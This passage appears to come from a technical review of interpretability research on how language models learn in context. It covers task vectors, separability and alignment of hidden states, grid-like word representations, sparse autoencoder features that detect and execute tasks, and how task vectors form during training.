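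These results are weaker evidence about the task than they seem. Both prompts contain the same test input, and in Llama 3 Tang and colleagues patch layer 30 of 32, where the hidden state probably already contains the answer. They also chose the subspace for its relation to the correct answers. The patch may therefore carry the answer ("Paris") rather than the task ("name the capital"). Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their vector from a prompt with a different test input.

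The same objection applies to a test in which Tang and colleagues swapped relations. They projected the state for one relation of an entity onto the subspace and inserted the result into a run on another relation of the same entity. The model then followed the inserted relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for a subspace fitted to an unrelated task. The effect clearly depends on which subspace is used, but the inserted state could again have contained the finished answer.

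A further test used prompts for five relations in three formats. Within the subspace, the states clustered by relation and very little by format, while in the other dimensions they clustered by format and very little by relation. Superficial features of the prompt therefore have little effect on where a state lies in the subspace. But this doesn't show that the subspace encodes the relation itself, because the relations also have different answers, and a subspace that encoded only answers would also separate capitals from languages.

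The rest of the hidden state also contains task information. Tang and colleagues took the changes that demonstrations cause in the hidden state and added them to zero-shot runs. Adding only the changes outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy with one demonstration and 58% with twelve, while adding only those inside it gave 51% and about 66%.

### Separability and alignment

In classification, one can directly measure how the last token's hidden state comes to favour the correct label. Yang and colleagues define two properties for this in their work on the geometry of hidden states. For many test inputs labelled A or B, let $S(u)$ be the share of hidden states $h$ that a direction $u$ places on the correct side, with $u \cdot h \ge 0$ for label A and $u \cdot h < 0$ for label B. One property, separability, is the maximum of $S(u)$ over all directions.

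However, which label the model scores higher depends on the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors, $e_A - e_B$, and the model can't use the best direction instead. Yang and colleagues prove that accuracy can't exceed the separability, and that it equals the separability if the best direction is aligned with $e_A - e_B$ and no other word scores higher than both labels.

Suppose $e_A - e_B$ points along the first axis. Two positive reviews have the hidden states $(0.2, 2)$ and $(-0.2, 2)$, and two negative ones have $(0.2, -2)$ and $(-0.2, -2)$. The second coordinate separates the two classes perfectly, but the model's prediction depends on the first, so it gets only two of the four right. If a later layer rotates all the states 90 degrees clockwise, they become $(2, -0.2)$, $(2, 0.2)$, $(-2, -0.2)$ and $(-2, 0.2)$, and the model gets all four right, although separability is 100%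 both before and after the rotation.

Separability rises in the early layers and alignment in the later ones, and demonstrations mainly improve alignment. In Llama 2 70B, the number of directions along which the states vary substantially first grows and then shrinks across the layers when the prompt includes demonstrations, but keeps growing on zero-shot prompts. In this sense, demonstrations lead the model into a smaller region of activation space.

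The contraction seems to remove irrelevant information. Yang and colleagues took hidden states from the layers where alignment has just begun to rise, kept only their ten main directions of variation, and applied the unembedding matrix. Accuracy was more than 10 points higher than with the full states. When they replaced the labels in the demonstrations with symbols such as "@" and "#", the number of directions still rose and fell, but alignment improved much less and accuracy was lower.

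Accuracy depends on both separability and alignment. Removing the top 10% of previous-token heads, which drive separability, lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 33.1%. Removing the top 10% of induction heads, which drive alignment, lowered it to 2.5%, while removing random heads lowered it by little more than one percentage point.

Some of the removed heads may not be literal induction heads. Yang and colleagues identified induction heads by their attention on the few-shot prompts themselves, where function vector heads also attend to the labels. Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, they did not protect function vector heads from removal. The experiment shows that heads that attend to the earlier labels produce the alignment, but not whether they do so by copying label words or by supplying a task representation.

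### Words arranged like a grid

Demonstrations can also change how a model represents the words in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "opera", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a random walk that moved from each word to one of its neighbours, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words. The model had to continue the walk with a neighbouring word, although the prompt never mentioned a grid.

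After about 1,000 words, the model put about 90% of its probability on valid neighbours. Park and colleagues then averaged the hidden states for each word at layer 26 and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. The 16 points formed a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. The model also learned to represent a ring from pairs of neighbouring words.

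To follow this process, they used the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert \bar{h}_i - \bar{h}_j \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{h}_i$ is the average hidden state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations, which allows it to do the task.

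*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, in which the model doesn't need a map. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so an induction head always gives a valid answer by copying the word that followed the current word last time.

Copying could create the grid as a by-product. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state, and the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's state therefore contains some information about all its neighbours. Arditi imitated this by starting with random vectors and adding to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. After one step, the plot showed a clear grid.

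A row of three words A, B and C shows why. If their vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the squared distance between any two is 2. After mixing, the vectors become $A + B$, $B + (A + C)/2$ and $C + B$. The squared distance between neighbours falls to 0.5, while the squared distance between A and C remains 2.

Arditi also removed heads from the real model:

| Heads removed | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid in the plot |
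|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Clear |
| 32 induction heads | about 40% | Still there |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | Disrupted |

Removing 32 random heads left about 85%. The second row supports the by-product explanation because it shows that an intact grid is not enough for good performance. The grid could still be useful, since induction heads may read it. Arditi also points out that the explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

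### Tests of whether the model uses the grid

In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) tested the grid directly by removing the three dimensions that held most of it over ten walks. The probability on valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. After Ransome had removed 32 copying heads, removing the subspace as well lowered the probability from 28% to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%.

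The subspace therefore matters, but perhaps not as a map. On the neighbour-mixing account, its dimensions contain information about the current and previous words, which induction also needs. Ransome found that rearranging the same words on the grid produced a new subspace that hardly overlapped with the old one, and attributes this to neighbour mixing.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) paired prompts based on a grid of words with prompts based on a ring, so that both prompts in a pair ended in the same word. They then patched the last token's entire hidden state from the grid prompt into the ring prompt. This shifted the model's preference towards the final word's neighbours in the grid, by 60% of the way at layer 16 and 99% at layer 30. By layer 26, the patch favoured even those grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring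 prompt. They take this as evidence that the model does more than local copying.

But the grid prompt was 1,400 words long, and an induction head could have collected those neighbours from it before the patch. A late hidden state can contain such a list of likely next words without containing a map of the grid, a problem that Tang and colleagues' test shares.

Their steering test is better evidence that the model represents which graph it is in. They subtracted the average hidden state for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts and added a multiple of the difference to new ring prompts. This single vector recovered 45% of the preference for the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels recovered almost nothing. However, the vector had much less effect on neighbours that the prompt had not shown side by side, which suggests that copying still supplies many of the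 specific words.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also mixed walks from both graphs and found the grid and the ring in perpendicular subspaces, which they consider hard to explain by copying. The results from their measure of structure are less clear. In one experiment, normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the ring became visible, although a lower value should mean a better match. They conclude that copying and a representation of the graph operate together.

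### A task that copying cannot solve

A model can always produce a valid next word in these walks by copying, so they are a poor test of whether it can use a map. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, followed the walk with a few pairs of words that were two steps apart in a fixed direction, then asked the model for the partner of a new word. Such pairs never occur side by side in the walk.

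Lepori and colleagues tested four open models, OLMo 2 13B and three versions of Gemma 3, and all of them struggled. They scored about 40% on the four-by-four grid, even though their hidden states encoded the grid. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt instead listed every word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely "inert". Commercial reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable.

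Even predicting the next word of the walk became much harder when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, although the hidden states reflected the grid just as well. This fits the copying explanation, because a formatting token has no neighbours on the grid for an induction head to copy.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (September 2026) improved performance on the two-step task by putting complete solved problems before the test problem. Each demonstration had its own walk, arrangement of words and two-step pairs, so none could reveal where the words were in the test problem. Accuracy still rose in nine models from seven families, and it rose even when the demonstrations used graphs of a different shape.

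The demonstrations did not improve the map. Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear probe that projects the hidden states onto a plane (or four dimensions for one of the five graphs) and predicts which words are neighbours. The probe worked about equally well with 0 and with 32 demonstrations. But a probe trained on few-shot prompts failed on zero-shot prompts, so the demonstrations had moved the map to a different subspace. The average shift was nearly perpendicular to the original subspace, but most directions are nearly perpendicular to each other in thousands of dimensions, so the probe's failure is better evidence of the move.

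Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map from the hidden states of the walk, retraining the probe and erasing again to remove whatever remained. For comparison, they erased random subspaces of the same size, changing the hidden states by the same amount. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the right answer more than erasing a random subspace did. This difference was larger with demonstrations than without, so the map had more influence on the answer once the model had seen solved problems. The researchers describe the model's use of the map as partial and note that shortcuts, such as ruling out some candidate words, also contribute to the improvement.

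In the middle and later layers, the last token also gave a larger share of its attention to the walk and a smaller share to the two-step pairs when the prompt included demonstrations. We would expect this change from attention steering, but the measurement doesn't show whether the change in attention makes the model use the map or whether the map's new position causes the change in attention.

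## Sparse features that detect and carry out a task

Hu and colleagues could label the directions in their subspace because numbers have units and tens. For antonyms or translation, nobody knows in advance which directions to look for. A sparse autoencoder can supply candidates, because it learns thousands of directions from ordinary text without being trained for a particular task. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used these directions to decompose task vectors and trace how demonstrations produce them.

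### Writing a hidden state as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's hidden states, without changing the model. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, the sparse code, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

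The function $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, and in some designs small positive ones too, so most of $z$ is zero. Each position in $z$ is a feature. The number there is the feature's activation, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. A common training objective is to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i$$

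The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous activations. (TopK autoencoders instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.)

Suppose the hidden state is $(1.2, 1.6)$ and three features have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Activations of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two features rebuild the state exactly, and an activation of 2 on the third alone does too. The activations add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the single feature.

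A feature can be easier to name than a raw direction because it is inactive on most text. Nearly every hidden state has a non-zero dot product with a given direction, whereas a feature may be active on fewer than one token in a hundred. Researchers can collect the passages where the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. A plausible name is still weak evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that, in several tests, autoencoders trained on language models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on trained models.

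### Why task vectors are hard to decompose

The obvious way to decompose a task vector is to pass it through an autoencoder's encoder. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried this with Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer model, using autoencoders they had trained for it. On average, more than ten features were active, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector had noticeably less effect than the original. In an earlier report from 2024, they had also found that reconstruction badly damaged the vector for translating English into Spanish.

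One reason is that the autoencoder learned from individual hidden states, while a task vector is an average over many. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed that such a mismatch can mislead in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They studied vectors made by subtracting the average hidden state for one set of answers from that for another. For a vector related to accepting correction, the strongest feature in Gemma 2 2B had an activation of 95. The same feature had an activation of 89 for a vector of zeros, and most of the other top features were also the same.

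The cause was the encoder's bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$. Ordinary hidden states share a large component regardless of the text, and the bias cancels it. Subtracting one hidden state from another removes that component, but the encoder still applies the bias, so features appear that have nothing to do with the resulting vector. Making the vector longer does not restore the component. Subtraction can also give a feature a negative coefficient, which an autoencoder without negative activations cannot express.

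This only partly applies to Kharlapenko and colleagues' vectors, because a plain average of hidden states keeps the shared component. Function vectors, which contain only the outputs of some attention heads, are probably closer to the case Mayne and colleagues describe. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids the mismatch by training an autoencoder on the steering vectors themselves.

### Cleaning a task vector

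Kharlapenko and colleagues kept the ordinary autoencoder but chose the features by their effect on the model's answers. Their procedure, task vector cleaning, works as follows:

1. Pass the task vector through the encoder to get a starting list of coefficients, $\theta$.
2. Decode $\theta$ into a vector $v_\theta$ and add it to the arrow's hidden state in zero-shot prompts.
3. Adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent, with the model and the autoencoder fixed, to minimise

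$$-\,\text{average of } \ln P\big(y \mid x,\, v_\theta\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

Here $x$ is the test input and $y$ the correct output. The penalty works as in Hu and colleagues' search for attention heads. With $\lambda = 0.02$, for example, dropping a feature with a coefficient of 5 lowers the penalty by 0.1, so the feature is kept only if dropping it would raise the first term by more than 0.1 nats.

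Optimising on 24 input-output pairs per task was enough. In Gemma 1 2B, cleaning cut the number of active features by about 70% without weakening the vector. The reduction was 50 to 80% in a wider test that included Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried choosing a few features to match the task vector's coordinates as closely as possible, but this almost always gave worse results. Evidently, a small error in the coordinates can remove much of the effect.

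However, the objective rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to the original vector. Cleaned vectors often worked better than the originals, much like the vectors that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch. A feature that survives cleaning is a good candidate for part of the model's own mechanism, but researchers still have to check that it is active and affects the answer when the model reads real demonstrations.

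### Features before and after the answer

Many of the surviving features are active just before the model completes a task. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. The one for antonyms, number 11618 in layer 12, is also active in ordinary text, such as on the "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears.

A search for the features that influence the model's answers on few-shot prompts revealed another group, which they call task-detection features. These are active on the token that completes the task. For antonyms, the detection feature is number 11050 in layer 11, and the web text that activates it most includes "Upper Zone and 75 Bottles in Lower Zone". Averaged over all tasks, the two groups divide their activation among the tokens of a few-shot prompt very differently:

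| Token | Detection features | Execution features |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Arrow | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| Output | 96.8% | 6.5% |
| Line break | 0.01% | 0.5% |

In the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the two antonym features should therefore behave roughly like this:

| Token | Detection feature, layer 11 | Execution feature, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| hot | inactive | inactive |
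| → | inactive | no demonstration to go on yet |
| cold | active: "cold" completes a pair of opposites | mostly inactive |
| big | inactive | inactive |
| → | inactive | active: heads have read "cold" |
| small | active | mostly inactive |
| fast | inactive | inactive |
| → | inactive | active: later layers combine it with "fast" and give "slow" |

The model thus gathers information at the demonstration outputs and uses it later at the last arrow, as in the two-stage circuit of Bakalova and colleagues. The sparse features add human-readable labels for the information passed between the stages.

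### From detection to execution

To trace the connection, Kharlapenko and colleagues also trained autoencoders on every layer's attention outputs, as well as transcoders, which predict a multilayer perceptron's output from its input. They then estimated each feature's effect on the correct outputs by multiplying its activation by the gradient. They did this separately for arrows, outputs and other kinds of token. In the antonym circuit, the strongest path ran from the detection feature at the outputs through one attention feature to execution features at the arrows, in both the hidden state and the perceptron's transcoder.

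They did this for 23 tasks, most of them from Todd and colleagues, and measured how well the features they had found could do each task without the rest. With $m(C)$ for performance when only the circuit $C$ remains, $m(\varnothing)$ for performance with nothing left and $m(M)$ for the full model, the measure is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the average log-probability of the right answer is −1 in the full model, −6 with everything removed and −3 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 3/5 = 0.6. Circuits of 500 nodes also averaged 0.6, where a node is one feature at one kind of token. They therefore failed to recover about 40% of the performance, although Kharlapenko and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 17 and left the earlier layers untouched.

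A circuit of this kind may also rely on information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The search treats this error, $h - \hat{h}$, as a separate node. The method comes from earlier work on Pythia-70M, where about 100 features explained most of the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the error nodes from the hidden states severely disrupted that model, so the named features depended on errors that nobody had interpreted.

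The most direct test of the link was to remove each task's strongest detection feature and measure the activation of its strongest execution feature. That activation fell substantially for most tasks. Among the translation tasks, removing one task's detection feature also weakened the execution features of others.

During this test, Kharlapenko and colleagues held all attention patterns fixed. The heads attended to the same tokens, so the fall must come from the content they copied and what the perceptrons did with it. This is good evidence that detection features supply value content for a task representation. The test doesn't show whether they also make the outputs attract more attention, as the clear demonstrations did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

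The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into gerunds. For professions, this may be because the strongest detection feature is active almost only on the word "journalist", so removing it would leave the features for other professions intact.

### How specific the features are

Kharlapenko and colleagues added execution features to zero-shot prompts one at a time and found that most helped with just one task. The exceptions mostly helped with related tasks. Translation tasks, for instance, shared a general feature for switching languages and needed another feature to specify the language. Detection features were similarly specific when added to the output of a dummy demonstration. Removing a task's most important nodes until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 also did little harm to other tasks, except related ones.

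The steering results look cleaner than they are, because Kharlapenko and colleagues rescaled the scores within each task, set small ones to zero and left out features with little effect on any task. On this scale, a task's best feature stands out even if it helps only a little. Single features could only partly replace the full task vector. Subtracting features from prompts with 32 demonstrations had much less task-specific effects than adding them to zero-shot prompts, and subtracting features unrelated to the task considerably harmed performance. Kharlapenko and colleagues concluded that steering alone may not be enough to analyse the mechanism.

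The names of some features also overstate what they detect. One detection feature is active on country names generally, such as in "Bulgaria's president", and another on gerunds, such as in "by sending". They respond to a kind of output, not to the relation between an input and its output. That may be enough for familiar tasks, since Pan and colleagues found that models can recognise a task from its inputs and labels even when these are not correctly paired. But a feature for countries cannot represent a new mapping between arbitrary words. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes the model classifies the task instead of learning it.

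Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, found features that are less tied to one task. They looked for features whose activation rises or falls with how much a set of demonstrations helps, and used them to choose demonstrations for Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracy on four classification datasets was 77.3% with features from the same dataset and 76.1% with features from a different one, compared with 74.9% for the best other methods. This evidence is only correlational, and much of the gain may not depend on the particular features. Ranking demonstrations by the selected features alone gave an accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 72.1% for choosing them at random.

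### Dependence on the autoencoder

Kharlapenko and colleagues found execution features in Gemma 2 2B as well, with about the same specificity, but they traced the circuit only in Gemma 1 2B. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, provide a separate test on Gemma 2 2B with three types of autoencoder, all trained on the same layer and each with about 65,000 features. For four in-context tasks, they selected the features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of the prompts the model answered correctly. Then they removed the selected features together, while keeping the reconstruction error so that it could not distort the result. Accuracy fell from 100% to the following values, with the number of removed features in brackets:

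| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word after a repeated sequence | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Give the label for certain trigger words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Apply a rule with made-up words | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translate a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

Removing the same number of other features with similar activity left average accuracy between 92 and 99%, so a small set of features matters for each task, including tasks with made-up words. How much these features seem to matter depends heavily on the autoencoder. With the same model and hidden states, 78 features from the ReLU autoencoder accounted for a 29-point loss in accuracy on the rule task, while 20 from the Matryoshka autoencoder accounted for an 82-point loss.

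A feature that tracks the task may not help carry it out. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, a few features closely tracked quantities such as the number of marked tokens, but setting those features to zero hardly affected accuracy.

Even two autoencoders of the same type can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that just 30% of the features were shared between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 and found better agreement, with a feature from one run having a close match in about 75%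 of the others on average. Features that recurred almost every time carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that almost never recurred were mostly active on word fragments or punctuation, and together they spanned much the same subspace in every run.

Neither study examined task features. Execution features may well be among the stable ones, since they clearly affect the model's answers. Retraining Kharlapenko and colleagues' autoencoders with new starting weights would test this. Until then, the evidence that the antonym task has some direction of its own in layer 12 is stronger than the evidence that feature 11618 is the right unit for describing it.

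## How task vectors arise during training

The experiments so far mostly examine finished models, so they don't explain why task vectors exist. Next-token training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct token, which doesn't require a vector that stands for the task. Xie and colleagues' theory suggests that one might form anyway because, if many prompts follow the same pattern, a model can first infer the pattern and then use the same computation for all of them. But the model could also work out each answer directly from the demonstrations. To see which happens, and when, researchers have trained small models on tasks they chose themselves.

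### Small models trained from scratch

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on prompts that consisted only of demonstrations. In their main task, each prompt had its own six weights $w$, and each input $x$ had the output $y = w \cdot x$. They drew each prompt's weights at random from around one of six centres, from $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$.

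The test for a task vector follows Hendel and colleagues' method, except that the hidden state comes from the last output in the demonstrations and is injected at a special token that opens every prompt. A task vector has formed if the model's error on the zero-shot prompt with the injected state is close to its error with demonstrations.

In a three-layer model, the vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The error with real demonstrations was somewhat lower. A vector that identified only the right centre would leave an error of at least 0.375, because the weights vary around each centre. The vector therefore seems to have carried some information about the particular weights, which were new to the model. However, this result relied on 50 prompts for each list of weights, and with a single prompt the vector did no better than guessing. The model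 has only one prompt in an ordinary run, so the result does not show that the model relies on such a vector to answer.

The attention patterns suggest how the task vector forms. In the second layer, each output attended to itself and to the output before it, so the model could update a running summary of the task. Each input attended mainly to the output just before it, where that summary was stored.

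Several changes made the vector weaker or spread it out:

- **Prompt format.** No vector formed when the prompts had an arrow between input and output. Yang and colleagues suspect that language models use the arrow to collect task information because they know its meaning from ordinary text, which these small models had never seen.
- **Depth.** With five or six layers, no single layer held a usable vector for the six-dimensional task, although the models still learned it.
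- **Width.** Increasing the hidden state from 64 to 256 numbers made the vector less distinct in regression. It made the vector clearer in a task with discrete tokens, where the output was $(ax + b) \bmod 1000$ and the demonstrations revealed $a$ and $b$.
- **Number of demonstrations.** The vector was often clearest just as the error levelled off, for example around the fourth demonstration in some models, and then became more diffuse.

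Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a regression problem directly from the demonstrations and so don't need to store an intermediate summary. Another experiment fits this explanation. They let each token attend to only the last three, five or seven tokens, so the model couldn't look back at early demonstrations and had to pass on what it learned from them. With this restriction, a five-layer model kept a stable task vector, though its predictions with demonstrations became slightly worse.

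### Forcing a vector to form

Yang and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards a usable vector at a chosen layer:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[\, \ell\big(M(P_i),\, y_{i+1}\big) + \ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}};\, \tau_i),\, y_{\text{test}}\big) \Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction error, $M$ is the model, and $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ demonstrations and the next input. The first term is the ordinary objective. The second requires the model to answer a new test input from $\tau_i$ alone, where $\tau_i$ is the hidden state at the chosen layer after $i$ demonstrations.

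In eight-layer models trained without the second term, the vector did barely better than guessing. When the term was included, the vector did almost as well as real demonstrations, as long as the chosen layer was not among the first. Performance with real demonstrations was about the same with or without the term in the three synthetic tasks. A model can therefore learn in context equally well whether or not it has a task vector in one place.

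Having a vector did help with some unfamiliar prompts. Models with a forced vector coped much better when the rule for the discrete tokens changed partway through the prompt, and they did better on artificial languages when some of the demonstrations were wrong. But they did worse in linear regression when the inputs or weights were much larger than in training. The benefits may come partly from the second term itself, since it gives the model more examples to learn from.

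### Separating tasks and applying them

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) call the first of Hendel and colleagues' two stages an encoder, which separates the tasks, and the second a decoder, which applies a different procedure to each. They add the claim that the two abilities develop together during training, because separating tasks is useful only if later layers treat them differently.

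The test used a 12-layer transformer and regression problems with 16 dimensions. In each problem, only four of the 16 weights were non-zero, and these four always formed one of four fixed blocks. A model that has identified the block needs about four demonstrations to find the weights, one per unknown, while a model that hasn't may need up to 16. How quickly the error falls as demonstrations are added therefore shows whether the model has identified the block.

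At first, the hidden states for all four blocks overlapped, and the model treated every problem as 16-dimensional. Then the states for the first block separated from the rest, and at the same point the model began to solve that block's problems in four dimensions. Later the other three blocks separated too, and the model's errors on their problems fell.

To test whether the separation mattered, Han and colleagues replaced hidden states in the fifth layer with the average for another block. When the last three blocks still shared a cluster, swaps among them did little harm, but swaps with the first block greatly increased the error. By the end of training, swaps between any two blocks greatly increased it. The order of events varied, however, and in one repetition with a different random start, the errors for all four blocks fell together.

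Blocks that shared some dimensions never fully separated during training. Tasks in ordinary text also overlap, so a language model may not form a distinct vector for each one. The results are less clear when the tasks are different families of functions. Han and colleagues report in their main text that the hidden states overlapped because one procedure could solve several families, but in an appendix they report clear separation.

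### Decodability and accuracy

For language models, Han and colleagues measured how well one can tell the task from a hidden state. They collected the states of 100 prompts per task at the token just before the answer. For each state $h$, they found its ten nearest neighbours and let them vote on the task. The task decodability score is the share of states for which the vote is correct:

$$\text{TD} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(h, z) \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{z}(h) = z\big]$$

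$S$ is the set of all states with their true tasks $z$, and $\hat{z}(h)$ is the task that wins the vote. If seven of a state's neighbours come from AND prompts and three from OR prompts, $\hat{z}(h)$ is AND.

The tasks had similar inputs, so the words in the prompt could not reveal the task. In one group, the model had to find the first word of a given part of speech, such as a noun or verb, in a sentence. In the other, it had to combine two five-digit binary numbers with an operator such as AND or XOR. Each group also had a control task with random answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy tended to be higher on tasks with higher decodability. AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed clear clusters, whereas XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with the control. The correlation also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, three sizes of Gemma 2 and Mamba 8B.

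During the training of OLMo 7B, decodability and accuracy rose together, but gradually, unlike the sudden changes in the small model. Function vector heads in Pythia also strengthened gradually. Decodability and accuracy could have risen together because separating the tasks helps the model answer, or because both improve as the model gets better in general.

Han and colleagues therefore intervened. They fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, or used prompts that gave a stronger signal of the task. All the scores below are with four demonstrations:

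| Intervention | Decodability, parts of speech | Accuracy | Decodability, binary numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Fine-tune the first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Fine-tune the last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Stronger prompts | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the first ten layers helped most, as the encoder-decoder account predicts. But it also changed the input to all the later layers, so better separation may not explain the whole gain. The other rows show that decodability and accuracy do not always rise together. Fine-tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy on binary numbers by 40 points without changing decodability, which was measured at a middle layer. With stronger prompts, the parts of speech were almost perfectly decodable, but accuracy was only half as high as with the first ten layers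 fine-tuned, so a model can perform a task badly even when the task is easy to decode.

### A task representation that steers later attention

In the encoder-decoder account, the model finishes the task representation before using it. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, propose that the model builds the representation over several layers, and that the partial representation determines what the model reads next.

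In their theory, each layer passes a small, fixed amount of information between tokens. Every demonstration contributes a few numbers, attention averages them over all $N$ demonstrations, and the model adds the result to a growing function vector $\Phi$:

$$\varphi_{\ell+1} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_{\ell+1}(x_i, y_i, \Phi_\ell), \qquad \Phi_{\ell+1} = (\Phi_\ell,\; \varphi_{\ell+1})$$

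The function $\lambda_{\ell+1}$ determines what each demonstration contributes. It depends on $\Phi_\ell$, so the result of one layer can change what the demonstrations contribute in the next. In a real transformer, the perceptrons would compute these contributions and the attention heads would average them.

For linear regression with unknown weights $\theta$, the simplest choice is $\lambda = y_i\, W x_i$, where $W$ picks out one direction. Averaging this over the examples gives a noisy measurement of $\theta$ along that direction. A model with many layers can use earlier measurements to set each new direction, while a one-layer model has to set all of them in advance.

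This flexibility helps only if an earlier result changes which direction is worth measuring next. Suppose $\theta$ has three coordinates. The first is 1 or −1. If it is 1, the second is ±0.7 and the third is 0. If it is −1, the second is 0 and the third is ±0.7. A two-layer model can measure the first coordinate, then whichever of the other two is non-zero, and get a signal of ±0.7. A one-layer model, also limited to two measurements, can't use the first result to choose the second measurement. It can measure along $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ to cover both coordinates, but the signal is only about ±0.5, with the same noise.

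Raj and Reddy's main task extends this tree to eight levels. By the fifth level, the signal is about 0.18 if the model chooses each direction as it goes, but about 0.04 if it has to cover all the branches at once. The noise is 0.1, so only the first signal exceeds it.

Deep models did better on the tree than shallow models trained with the same total budget, though not as well as the theory allows. When the weights followed an ordinary Gaussian distribution, depth gave no advantage. This also fits the theory, because for Gaussian weights the best directions to measure don't depend on earlier results.

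To test whether the deep model selects its measurements this way, Raj and Reddy recorded the key matrices from a run on one branch of the tree and inserted them into a run on another, from a chosen layer onwards. The error rose sharply if the branches split near the root and the replacement began in an early layer, but hardly changed if the branches were close together or the replacement began late. In this model, the perceptrons compute the key matrices from the function vector, and the keys determine how much each demonstration's output counts. The task representation therefore steers attention, so both hypotheses describe parts of the same process.

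This is evidence that a transformer can learn to work this way, but not that language models do. The experiments cover only linear regression, and the architecture forces all information from the demonstrations into a pooled summary, so a function vector has to form. The theory also leaves out softmax, which lets an attention head pick out particular tokens, though small models with softmax attention showed a similar advantage of depth on the tree.

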